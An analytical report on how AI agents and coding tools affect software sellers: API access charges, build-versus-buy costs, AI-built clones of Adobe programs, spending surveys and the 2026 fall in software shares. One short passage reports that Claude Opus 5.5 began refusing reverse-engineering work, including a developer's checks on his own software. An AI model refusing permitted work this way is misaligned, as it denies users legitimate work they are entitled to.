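ServiceNow justifies charging by arguing that an agent gets more than data. In an example from ServiceNow (2026), someone asks Anthropic's Claude about access to company systems. ServiceNow's software checks what the person already has and finds five missing items. After the person reviews the list, the software sends each request to the right people for approval. A general-purpose agent couldn't do this safely without knowing who may approve what. The analyst Josh Bersin, in *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026), notes that ServiceNow checks each agent's identity, limits its permissions and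 records its actions. But Bersin couldn't tell how ServiceNow would enforce the business rules held in other companies' programs, such as Workday's or SAP's.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, is also opening its system to outside agents and charging for each call they make. Its chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, has said these charges could bring in considerable money. Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, described ServiceNow's charge as essentially a tax on customers who use outside agents with their own data.

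The revenue from such a tax depends on rates that customers have not yet accepted. Suppose the customer in the invented example buys its agent from another company, each of the 240,000 tasks takes five operations in the old program, and the program's seller charges 10 cents per operation. The seller would collect $120,000, a quarter of the seat revenue it lost. Most of that would be profit, because the agent's seller pays for the inference. To recover the full $480,000, the program's seller would have to charge 40 cents per operation, or $2 per task, on top of what the customer already pays for the agent.

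SAP, the German company whose software runs many large firms' accounts and supply chains, restricted agents' access. Its API policy of April 2026 prohibits AI systems that plan and carry out a series of API calls unless they use a route that SAP has endorsed (SAP, 2026). SAP may slow down, suspend or end access for those who break the rules, and it forbids customers to get around the rules with custom code, proxies or impersonation. PYMNTS reports that Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, set a simpler limit by capping agents' requests through one connection at 5,000 a day or 50,000 a month, with room for exceptions.

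SAP (2026) gave customers technical reasons for such limits, saying that agent traffic had surged, that unapproved agents could get past security controls, and that bursts of requests put a load on systems designed for ordinary use. These are real problems, but the policy also favours SAP's own agents, which already use an approved route. SAP's users' group in German-speaking countries objected, as did partners who had built connections to other companies' AI tools. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged customers to push back before enforcement began on 9 June, and warned of a price rise in 2027 that SAP wasn't yet discussing.

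SAP has since tried to reassure customers. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, told investors that customers wouldn't have to pay for access to their own data. At a customer event in June, an SAP expert said the policy was "not about shutting doors", according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026). *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that by late October SAP was describing its strategy as open, and that its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said outside agents could work fully with its systems through its agent gateway. This is compatible with the April policy, because SAP owns the gateway and can set the terms for using it.

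According to Deloitte, many companies assumed they could take data out of rented software and use it as they liked, and now find sellers restricting this and charging for it. Customers have some ways to resist. SAP acknowledges that its policy doesn't override any legal duty to let customers export their data. If the contract allows it, an agent could also avoid an API charge by operating a program through its ordinary screens, using only one seat. Higher access charges also give customers more reason to move their records to a rival or build a replacement. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud-computing business, has warned that sellers who try to protect their existing customer base in this way risk losing ground. When PYMNTS compared the charges and restrictions in May, no seller had yet tried either on large customers at scale.

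## Can companies build their own software instead of buying it?

Software sellers could lose whole contracts, not just some seats, because of coding agents if customers write their own programs or buy cheap copies from new rivals. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Nolan keeps hearing from engineers that software as a service is dying because "it's becoming so easy to recreate the functionality that you want".

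### Writing a program and owning it

Writing code is 10% of a software engineer's job, according to *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge. The other 90% is maintaining the program, expanding it and fixing it when unusual cases break it. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as a rule of thumb. If they were exact, a program would cost only 10% less if AI wrote all the code for free, and 55% less if AI also halved the rest of the work.

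A program needs more work once it is in use. Someone has to fix bugs, close security holes before attackers find them, and update the program when tax rules, privacy rules or the other programs it exchanges data with change. Employees also need help when they forget how to use it. A subscription pays for much of this, but a company that builds its own program has to do the work itself or pay someone else to.

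Suppose a company rents a program for $300,000 a year and is thinking of replacing it. The figures below are invented, but they show which costs matter.

| | Building cost | Cost per year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $0 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Build without AI | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Build with AI | $100,000 | $250,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Build with AI that also halves upkeep | $100,000 | $125,000 | $725,000 |

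Without AI, building costs $750,000 more than buying. If AI cuts the building cost by 90%, building becomes cheaper, but only by $150,000 over five years. It stays cheaper only while upkeep is below $280,000 a year, which is 12% more than the company expected to pay. One more part-time engineer could eliminate that saving. Keeping the old subscription for six months while staff test the new program would also eliminate it, because that costs $150,000.

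The case in the last row is much more threatening to the seller, because the company pays less than half the subscription price and could badly underestimate upkeep and still save money. So the argument about coding agents is mostly about upkeep, even though nearly all the demonstrations that get attention are of new programs.

Cheaper building alone lowers the cost of a failed attempt. If the new program proves unusable after a year and the company goes back to renting, its five-year bill without AI would be $2.45 million, or $950,000 more than if it had never tried. With AI, the bill would be $1.55 million, only $50,000 more. These figures leave out lost data and wasted staff time, which could be serious. Still, a manager who would never have risked $950,000 might well risk $50,000, so I expect many more attempts than lasting replacements.

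A new rival may be a bigger danger to the seller than the customer's own programmers, because it can spread the cost of maintenance across many customers. If it spends $2 million a year to maintain a program for 20 customers, that comes to $100,000 each. It could charge each of them $200,000, a third less than the established seller, and have $2 million a year left for sales staff and profit. Each customer would save $500,000 over five years and wouldn't have to maintain the software. But the rival first has to find 20 companies willing to move their data to a supplier with no track record.

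### How many companies have tried

The best-known figure on this comes from McKinsey's August 2026 survey, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying one or more software products or features because it could build them in-house with coding agents. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, and weighted the responses by each country's share of the world economy.

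McKinsey asked only people whose organisations regularly use AI, nearly nine in ten of the sample, so the figure would be about 28% of everyone surveyed. Technology companies were highest at 41%, which makes sense given how many programmers they employ. Healthcare providers and health insurers came next at 39%, but only 47 of them answered, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Other insurers were at 19% and the public and social sector at 17%.

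McKinsey's question is broad. An organisation that declined a $20-a-month add-on counts the same as one that turned down a new accounting system. The question is also about purchases that didn't happen, and a company can skip a new product while renewing every subscription it already has. The seller would then miss some growth but lose no existing revenue. McKinsey didn't ask how much money was involved, or whether the home-made tools worked and were still in use months later. Some of the tools may not have existed yet, since respondents said only that their organisations could build the functions themselves.

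Only about two in ten respondents said their organisations were using coding agents at scale, so some organisations must have made these decisions while still trying the agents out. Among the 92 respondents who reported the largest profits from AI, nearly half said their organisations had built software instead of buying it, against 31% of the rest. Building software might increase those profits, or well-run companies with good programmers might be better both at building software and at profiting from AI.

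Lieven Van der Veken, who co-wrote the survey, warns against concluding that companies should build everything themselves. He sees leading companies becoming more deliberate about what to buy and what to build.

A survey commissioned by EY (2026) suggests much more activity. It covered 534 American executives at the level of senior vice president or above and ran from 24 April to 17 May. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 87% said they were piloting or had fully deployed programmes to develop in-house software with AI. This is compatible with McKinsey's 32%, because a pilot can be very small and needn't replace anything the company pays for.

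EY's respondents were also optimistic. In its survey, 98% reported a positive return on their AI spending, while only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI. The two surveys asked different questions, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI.

EY's less flattering results are therefore more persuasive. In the same group, 72% said that problems with in-house, AI-built software were slowing progress. About a third named "shadow IT" as a barrier, meaning programs that employees set up without the IT department's knowledge, and similar shares named compliance and security. These problems all come with owning software. Shadow IT is especially awkward because nobody budgets for the upkeep of a program that the IT department doesn't know about.

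Running the agents costs money too. EY found that 82% of these leaders said their organisations were worried about the cost of tokens, but only 64% said their organisations both monitored token use and set clear limits on spending. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. The organisations that profited most from AI were about three times as likely as others to report that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, explains that the price of each token has fallen but companies' use of tokens has grown even faster. In the example, building is no longer cheaper than buying if the company budgets $250,000 for upkeep and then spends another $3,000 a month on tokens.

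### How much faster, and how good?

If upkeep costs $250,000 a year, building is cheaper than buying only when the program costs less than $250,000 to write. AI would have to cut the old cost of writing it by more than 75%.

In EY's survey, 94% of leaders said AI let their organisations build software faster than traditional methods. This is an opinion, and it could describe a gain of 5% or a tenfold one. Among McKinsey's respondents whose organisations use AI in software engineering, about a third said it had lowered that department's costs over the past year, and most of that third estimated the reduction at 10% or less. If the building cost in the example fell by 10%, building would come to $2.15 million and the company should keep renting.

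However, a department's costs are a poor guide to the cost of one program. A team that writes twice as many programs with the same staff and budget has halved the cost of each, but its manager would report no saving. Most software departments also spend much of their time on large, old systems, where a small change can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Writing a new program with a narrow purpose is much easier for an agent than changing one of these systems.

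Programmers in Anthropic's trial understood their code less well when an AI assistant had helped them. An agent that writes and tests a whole program might save far more time than that assistant did, but the program's owner could understand the code even less.

Some of the most dramatic reports of faster work come from people who decompile old video games, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. Volunteers used to take years to do this for a moderately sized game. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a website that hosted tools and files for such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. Koebler reports that its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, thought recent models such as GPT-6 Astra sped up the work significantly when people guided them and reviewed the code. Encounter also complained that other people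 rushed out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions.

This is one experienced person's account, without measurements, but it suggests that agents save the most time when they have an existing program to copy. A finished game shows exactly what the new code has to do, so an agent can compare its work with the original and try again. A company replacing rented software has part of this advantage, because its staff can see what the old program does. But the software runs on the seller's computers, and the customer usually can't examine the code that applies the rules.

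### The copies of Adobe and Microsoft programs

In early October, the software engineer Brandon Thomas released free imitations of seven Adobe programs. TechSpot's *Software is over* lists PhotoCraft, which imitates Photoshop; FilmCraft, which imitates the video editor Premiere; and imitations of Illustrator, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. Thomas built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and said Adobe's cancellation fees were part of his motive. His company, ArtCraft, soon added versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and by early November it also offered a computer-aided design program.

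The speed impressed people as much as the programs did. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just over two weeks before Guadamuz (2026) wrote *Recreating Adobe*. If Thomas did all the work in that time, it would be an extraordinary result. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote and how much Thomas directed. Thomas has 15 years of experience in the software industry, about ten of them with Rust, the language the copies are written in. An office manager without that experience would probably not have got as far with the same AI subscription.

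Thomas first promised "100% parity within a month", meaning the copies would do everything the originals do. He soon told programmers on the discussion site Hacker News that this would take months. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that he also called the project "not anywhere close to ready" there. The project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work, with an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more agent-hours needed for full parity.

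An agent-hour is an hour's work by one agent, so ten agents running day and night would get through 2,300 hours in about 10 days and 4,100 in about 17. If the estimate were right and the work divided neatly, the original promise wouldn't have been absurd. But on 4 November, about a month after the launch, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* described all the programs as still under development. The remaining work may be harder to estimate or divide than the roadmap implies, or Thomas may have run fewer agents.

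Early users disagreed about how well the copies worked. Harper (2026), in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*, called the Adobe set imperfect but "surprisingly functional", and Koebler described the Adobe and Office copies then circulating as mostly functional. People who tried to do a particular job were less satisfied. Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, tried to edit photographs in LightCraft, the copy of Lightroom, but it couldn't open his camera's RAW files, which hold unprocessed image data. Working with these files is a main reason for having Lightroom. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* found the programs easy to install and very small, at up to about 50 megabytes each, but reported "big problems" and concluded that they couldn't yet replace Photoshop or Premiere.

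A program that does 95% of what Photoshop does may be of little use to a photographer who needs something from the other 5%. A company that builds software for its own use has an easier job, because it can leave out features its staff don't use. The ArtCraft programs therefore probably understate what a customer could build for itself in a few weeks.

ArtCraft's programs are weaker evidence about the cost of owning software because they run on the user's computer, so ArtCraft doesn't have to keep a service available day and night or protect thousands of companies' records. Thomas asks users to report faults and contribute improvements, and plans to pay part of the development costs from another business, which sells access to AI image and video models. It is too early to know whether that will be enough.

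Adobe's customers have had cheap and free alternatives for years, too. TechSpot mentions GIMP, Krita and Photopea, and Creative Bloq mentions Affinity, which is now free. Adobe has gone on selling subscriptions, so a free program that does much the same job doesn't by itself end demand for a paid one. People might now be able to copy many more products this way, including business programs that no volunteer would have bothered to copy.

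### The copyright question

Thomas describes the programs as "clean-room" copies. In a traditional clean room, one group studies a product and writes down what it does. A second group, which has never seen the product's code, writes a new program from that description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to copy the start-up software of IBM's personal computer, which let other manufacturers make compatible machines.

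The clean-room method works because copyright protects the particular way a program is written, and anyone may write a different program that does the same thing. Bean Kinney's *512000 lines one night zero permission*, an article from an American law firm, explains that a company suing for infringement must prove that the defendant actually copied the protected work and that the result is "substantially similar" to the parts of the original that copyright protects. Good records kept during the clean-room work are evidence against both claims.

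ArtCraft says it worked from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave. For PhotoCraft, it used Adobe's published description of Photoshop's file format. Guadamuz writes that nobody yet knows whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny.

Using an AI model makes the claim harder to check. A clean room depends on the writers never having seen the original code, and a model is trained on an enormous amount of code. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about this, it answered that it couldn't always tell whether its code resembled something from its training. Adobe keeps Photoshop's code private, so the model is less likely to have learned it than the code of an open-source program. The copies also look like Adobe's programs, and a court could find the arrangement of menus and icons too similar even if all the code was new.

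Clean-room development was lawful long before AI, but only well-funded companies could afford it, and now individuals can too. Walled Culture, a website critical of copyright, argues that such projects effectively make copyright in commercial software moot. That goes too far, since distributing copies of Photoshop itself remains illegal. The site also expects lawsuits over the copied functions and familiar screens, and until courts decide some of them, a large company would be taking a legal risk by adopting the copies.

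A customer that builds a replacement for its own use distributes nothing, so the seller may never find out. But many software contracts forbid customers to reverse-engineer the product or use it to develop a competing one, and a customer could breach those terms without infringing any copyright.

### Who repairs it, and who is liable?

INSEAD Knowledge accepts that AI is very good at producing a first version of a program, but argues that companies buy software partly to transfer risk. A subscription brings security certificates, promises of compensation under European privacy law, and a supplier to sue if data leaks. A seller spreads the cost over thousands of customers, while a company that builds its own program bears it alone. If every company built its own software, each would end up with AI-written code that nobody understood and that couldn't exchange data.

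Walsh (2026) makes a similar case in *SaaSpocalypse now*. Morgan Browne, who runs the software company Enterpryze, told him that customers want "someone who will answer the phone". Browne also doubted that an AI could know how changing one part of a large business system would affect another. He has a commercial interest in saying this because he sells such systems, but buyers have the same worry.

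The part of the objection about code that nobody understands has weakened the most. If agents can help reconstruct a finished game's source code without documentation, they can also read a company's own program and describe what each part does. They can also repair many faults, as GLM-5.1 did in the harness tests, and stronger models have come out since. An employee's departure therefore does less damage than it used to. An agent still can't tell from the code alone why the finance department wanted a certain rule, or whether the rule is still correct.

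INSEAD Knowledge also argues that language models are inherently random, so they can't be as reliable as companies need. But the randomness is in the model, not in the software it writes. The same request can produce different code on different days, but an ordinary program, once written, runs the same way each time, and programmers can test it before anyone relies on it. The argument is stronger when an agent changes the code every week without thorough tests, since each change could introduce an error.

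Security is harder to judge. Agents can look for vulnerabilities in a company's code, but attackers have agents too. A seller with thousands of customers can afford full-time security specialists, while a company that builds its own program may have to rely on an agent and whichever employee is on duty.

A company that builds its own software with AI also takes on a new supplier. At the end of October, users complained that Claude Opus 5.5 had begun refusing reverse-engineering work. One of them, Jarred Walton, was only running checks on software he was developing himself, according to a report quoted by Walled Culture. His work had gone through without trouble until 31 October, and he could continue by switching to the older Opus 4.8. The inconvenience was small, but a company that depends on one AI model to maintain its payroll program would be exposed to similar changes in the model's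 rules or price. It can reduce this risk by making sure a second model can do the work.

Better agents do little about certification and liability. An auditor will want to know who approved a change and who can see the data, and a named person has to answer. Agents can collect the records, which should make audits cheaper. But in the example, if certification added $60,000 a year to upkeep, building would cost more than buying even if the code had cost nothing.

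A subscription also protects customers less than the INSEAD article suggests, though it does transfer some of the work and some of the loss to the seller. Software contracts commonly limit what the seller owes, often to about a year's fees. In the example that would be $300,000, which might not cover a serious leak. Under European privacy law, a company that decides how to use its customers' data remains responsible for it even when a supplier stores it.

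These costs vary widely with the program. A tool that books meeting rooms needs no certificate, and a failure is a brief inconvenience. An error in payroll means staff don't get paid. Agents that cut the cost of upkeep could make a booking tool worth building in-house long before a payroll system.

Customers can also push for lower prices just by threatening to build their own software. INSEAD Knowledge expects this to end sellers' habit of raising prices by 5% a year for features nobody requested. In the example, a customer that could build for $1.35 million has a good argument for paying no more than $270,000 a year. If the seller agrees, it keeps the customer and every seat but loses 10% of its revenue from that customer.

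## Is the money spent on AI being taken from software?

Benaich puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late summer. He also reports that the cost of inference at a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. The revenue growth makes it reasonable to suspect that AI companies are gaining at software companies' expense, but neither figure shows what customers stopped buying.

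The second figure holds the test score fixed, so it tracks the price of the same quality of work. A fall of 47% a quarter compounds to about 92% a year, so a task that cost $1 of inference would cost about 8 cents a year later. Many customers buy better models instead of keeping the saving. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analyses payments by business customers of Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software. In October, 69.5% of those customers' spending on models went to the most capable ones.

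Cheap inference also makes AI spending a poor measure of the damage to software companies. If a customer cancels a $240,000 subscription and does the same work with $24,000 of inference, the software company loses ten times what the AI company gains. Another customer might spend $240,000 on AI and keep all its subscriptions.

### What the labs have earned

Benaich's revenue figures match those in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published on 27 August. A run rate of $105 billion means the two companies were taking in almost $9 billion a month at the time, not that they had earned $105 billion or would do so.

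Anthropic recorded $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). The third quarter brought the nine-month total to about $33 billion, although You and Bye cite reports that the company's run rate had already reached $65 billion by the end of July.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Adding the figure of at least $40 billion that You and Bye give for OpenAI in August produces about $108 billion, so Anthropic's accounts support Epoch AI's estimate. But they also show growth slowing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 47% in that quarter, after 144% in the one before. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending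 on tokens by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, though they are a small part of either company's business.

A run rate can also include one-off sales, which annual recurring revenue leaves out, although Epoch AI thinks the two measures are probably similar for most AI companies. A run rate also does not distinguish customers with yearly contracts from those who pay by usage.

The combined figure is inexact because Anthropic and OpenAI count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and OpenAI books only its share. If the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. The Decoder notes that OpenAI must also pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030.

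Some of the labs' revenue comes from individuals who pay for their own subscriptions, not from companies' software budgets. Some also comes from software companies that pay to build the labs' models into their products, and those companies' customers may be spending as much on software as before.

### Three counts of who uses AI

It would be easier to believe that AI is taking money from software if nearly every company used AI heavily. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a page on the report's website, compares three measures of how many do. McKinsey surveyed people about their organisations, Ramp looked at payments, and the US Census Bureau surveyed a representative sample of American businesses.

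| | Who | When | What counted as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | Respondent reports regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp | US businesses among Ramp's customers | September 2026 | Business paid for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses | Period ending 3 May 2026 | Business used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks | 19.8% |

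Much of the gap comes from who is in each sample. In McKinsey's, 36% of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Most American businesses are small, so a representative sample includes many shops, builders and restaurants. Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, but only those that chose to use Ramp.

The sources also define AI adoption differently. Ramp counts only companies that pay for AI, even if nobody uses it, while McKinsey and the Census Bureau count companies whose staff use AI, even if they use only free chatbots. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025. It had previously asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, so a rise across that date may come partly from the new wording.

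Ramp's figure reached 56.8% in October, but it counts a business that spends $20 the same as one that spends $2 million. Kharazian finds that the median business spent $16.32 per employee that month, about a third of the price of one $50 software seat. The top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee. These businesses, largely venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, supplied 80% of what Ramp's customers spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. At $16 per employee, the typical business can't have moved much of its software budget to AI, although it could have cancelled a program that cheap AI made unnecessary.

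### Menlo's estimate of $177 billion

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), published on 3 November, provides the most direct evidence on where the money came from. It estimates that enterprise spending on deploying AI reached $176.8 billion by September, 5.4 times the $33 billion of 2025. Its main argument is that AI is enlarging the software market rather than displacing it. This conclusion suits Menlo, a venture capital firm that invests in both Anthropic and SaaS.

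The $176.8 billion is another run rate. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes that companies had not spent that much in the first nine months of the year. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), written for software executives and investors, treats the figure as a full year's spending. If spending was rising throughout 2026, the year's actual total will probably be lower.

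Menlo combines a market model with a survey. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. 岳 describes the $176.8 billion as a worldwide total, although the survey was American.

Menlo appears to have changed its definition of AI spending since the previous edition. *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) put 2025 spending at $37 billion, counting AI models, model training, AI infrastructure and applications. It left out chips, the cloud services that run models, and AI features inside existing software. Menlo now estimates spending on model development separately, at $102.5 billion a year, which may be why it lowered its 2025 figure to $33 billion. Growth from the original $37 billion would be 4.8-fold instead of 5.4-fold.

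Even the lower growth rate is very high, and most of the growth came from existing customers. The share of enterprises paying for AI rose only from 55% to 65%. THE Journal reports that average spending among respondents was 4.7 times the previous year's, but the median was 2.2 times. As in Ramp's data, a small group of very heavy spenders raised the total.

The labs' revenue provides a rough check on Menlo's total. Menlo assigns $122.7 billion of it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI together were at about $108 billion in the third quarter, including consumer spending. Google's sales and growth in September would have to account for at least $15 billion, and more if consumer spending is excluded. Part of the gap may arise because customers who buy from OpenAI through a cloud provider pay more than OpenAI records as revenue. Menlo's total looks somewhat high but believable.

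Other totals differ far more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares estimates for 2025 that range from Menlo's original $37 billion to IDC's $307 billion and Gartner's $1.478 trillion, a 40-fold spread. Gartner's figure for the AI market is larger than its figure for all software spending, so it must include much besides software. Dividing one firm's AI total by another's software total can therefore give very different answers, depending on which firms are chosen.

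### What displacement would look like

Take the customer with 400 seats, which pays $240,000 a year for its software, and suppose it starts spending $60,000 a year on AI.

| | Software | AI | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $240,000 | $0 | No change |
| Displacement | $180,000 | $60,000 | No change |
| Addition | $240,000 | $60,000 | No change |
| Money from wages | $240,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 less |

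The AI column alone doesn't distinguish the last three rows. Displacement requires software spending to fall, or at least to be lower than it would otherwise have been. With addition, the customer's total costs rise. If the money comes from wages, payroll falls and the software bill doesn't change.

However, if the customer saves the $60,000 by not replacing an employee who leaves, it also needs one fewer seat, so the seller loses $600 a year, or 1% of the money that moved to AI. If the employee used ten such programs, the sellers would lose 10% in total. Money that moves from wages to AI can therefore hurt software companies, but it should hurt them much less than money taken directly from software budgets.

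Forgone growth is harder to see. Suppose the customer had planned to add 40 seats for $24,000 and bought AI instead. Its software bill would still be $240,000, and its accounts would look the same as in the "addition" row, but the seller would have lost $24,000 in sales it expected. To detect this, someone has to estimate what customers would have bought without AI, because invoices show only what they did buy.

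### Where the new money came from

Menlo asked respondents which budgets paid for the increase in their AI spending. SaaStr reports that 55% was new money, 22% came from software budgets, and the rest came from labour and other budgets. The 22% is a share of the increase, about $140 billion, although SaaStr's headline implies that it is a share of the whole $177 billion.

| Source of the increase | Share | Approximate yearly amount |
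|---|---|---|
| New budget | 55% | $77 billion |
| Software budgets, spent on established sellers' AI products | 13% | $18 billion |
| Software budgets, spent with AI-native companies | 9% | $12.6 billion |
| Labour and other budgets | 23% | $32 billion |

Customers moved about $31 billion of software money to AI, but more than half stayed with established sellers, whose customers swapped existing licences for AI products. These sellers keep the revenue but take on the cost of inference. AI-native companies, which built their business around AI from the start, took $12.6 billion.

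Those sums are small beside what organisations spend on software. In July, Gartner (2026) put software spending at $1.271 trillion for 2025 (TelecomTV, *Gartner forecasts worldwide IT spending to grow 14.2% in 2026*). The $31 billion is about 2.4% of that, and the $12.6 billion is about 1%. Gartner also forecast that worldwide spending on information technology would rise 14.2% to $6.37 trillion in 2026.

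Software spending was also still growing. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that it would rise 15.2% in 2026, to $1.433 trillion. Gartner (2026) lowered that forecast in February, though it still described the market as promising. These totals probably include some AI products, so they could keep rising even if spending on older kinds of software fell.

Menlo's narrower, more relevant estimate covers rented business applications, a market it puts at more than $600 billion. It thinks AI cut that market's growth from about 13% to about 11%. On $600 billion, that would mean sales grew by about $66 billion in a year instead of $78 billion. The $12 billion difference is close to the $12.6 billion that went to AI-native companies. The two numbers look like the same estimate in two forms, so the slower growth shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

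Companies' purchases also suggest that most AI spending doesn't compete directly with office software. Of the $77.3 billion that Menlo attributes to AI applications, coding tools account for $34 billion and general chatbots and assistants for $25 billion. According to SaaStr's summary, only $7.8 billion, about 4% of all deployment spending, goes to AI products for customer service, IT, sales, marketing and personnel departments, where software sellers have many seats to lose.

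Ramp's data show a similar pattern, but one less favorable to software companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks these teams may be running chatbots that answer customers, work that employees have done using paid software seats. Four months of a new data series is thin evidence, but this is the sort of shift that would come before a cut in seats.

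### How much weight "new budget" can bear

Menlo's 55% figure depends on what respondents meant by new money. If a finance director makes room for a new $1 million AI budget by refusing the software team's request for an extra $1 million, the AI money is new on paper but has still displaced software spending. Respondents can far more easily say which budget line paid for a purchase than what the company would have done otherwise.

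Surveys by two other investors give different impressions of how much AI spending is new money. In Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value*, nearly half of 150 senior decision-makers had a dedicated, net-new budget line for AI. But 78% of respondents to a Battery Ventures survey paid for AI at least partly by reallocating existing technology budgets, and 46% combined reallocated money with new money. If the 46% are part of the 78%, nearly a third relied on reallocation alone.

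Battery's figures count companies rather than dollars, so they don't contradict Menlo's. A company that moves $10,000 from its software budget and adds $1 million of new money is counted in the 78%. Technology budgets also pay for computers, consultants and cloud services, which companies could cut instead of software. Still, Battery's result makes it hard to believe that existing suppliers have lost no money to AI.

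The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets* reports that AI providers accounted for 8% of spending by customers of Zip, which sells purchasing software. Like any figure for AI spending alone, this share can't show whether companies are shifting money from traditional software, though The Information presents it as further evidence that they are. A company that keeps paying $1 million for its old software and adds $87,000 of AI also ends up with an AI share of 8%.

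Software companies lose some sales to AI without any money moving from a software budget to an AI budget. Menlo's question about the source of AI money could easily miss purchases that companies skipped because they could build the software themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about those skipped purchases in McKinsey's survey.

The evidence for money moving from wages is even weaker. Menlo's 23% combines labour with other budgets, so the labour share could be anywhere below that. SaaStr says it pays for its own agents with money saved by not replacing staff who left, and that it now has three people and more than 20 agents.

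Contracts delay all of these effects, since a customer that overspends on AI usually can't cut its subscriptions before renewal. SaaStr reports that the average enterprise in Menlo's survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, though the median was only about 1.2 times. The delay is getting shorter because customers are signing shorter contracts. Only 29% of Battery's respondents were signing technology contracts of 25 months or longer, compared with 64% of organisations historically. Battery attributes this to how quickly AI is changing and to companies still experimenting with it. A seller whose customers used to renew every three years may now have to persuade them every year to renew rather than spend the money on AI.

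## Why did software shares fall in 2026, and what have they done since?

Shares in American software companies lost about a third of their value between late October 2025 and April 2026, while analysts were still forecasting higher profits. By October 2026 the shares had recovered most of the loss. The fall began before Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, and AI was not the only cause.

### From October 2025 to the April low

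The S&P 500 software and services index, which covers large listed American software and IT services companies, peaked at the end of October 2025, according to 第一财经. Shares in some big software companies had been falling for longer. Bloomberg (2026) reported in early February that Salesforce was 48% below its December 2024 record high and ServiceNow was 57% below its January 2025 peak.

Nearly all software shares did badly in January 2026. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), a fund of software shares, fell 15%, its worst month since 2008. Anthropic launched Cowork that month, but company results also disappointed investors. ServiceNow's shares fell 10% after its results and SAP's fell 15%. Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value in one day because slower growth in its cloud business made investors more anxious about its heavy spending on AI.

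On 30 January, Anthropic published 11 free Cowork plugins for sales, finance, legal and other work. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) notes that they ran only on Apple computers, as part of a research preview. Anthropic said the legal plugin could automate work such as contract review, but told users to have a licensed attorney check everything it produced.

The steepest fall came two trading days later, on Tuesday 3 February. *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* (Reinicke, Easton and Ren) puts the day's loss at about $285 billion. That figure includes financial services and asset management companies as well as software, and the sell-off followed the plugins. Some later accounts wrongly treat the whole amount as a loss in software shares. One of them, 商傳媒's *AI代理服務興起衝擊訂閱模式 多檔軟體股價昨日重挫* (2026), also wrongly ties it to Cowork's launch in January. A Goldman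 Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6% that day and IGV fell 4.6%. An index of financial services firms fell almost 7%, according to *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout* (Easton, Ren and Reinicke).

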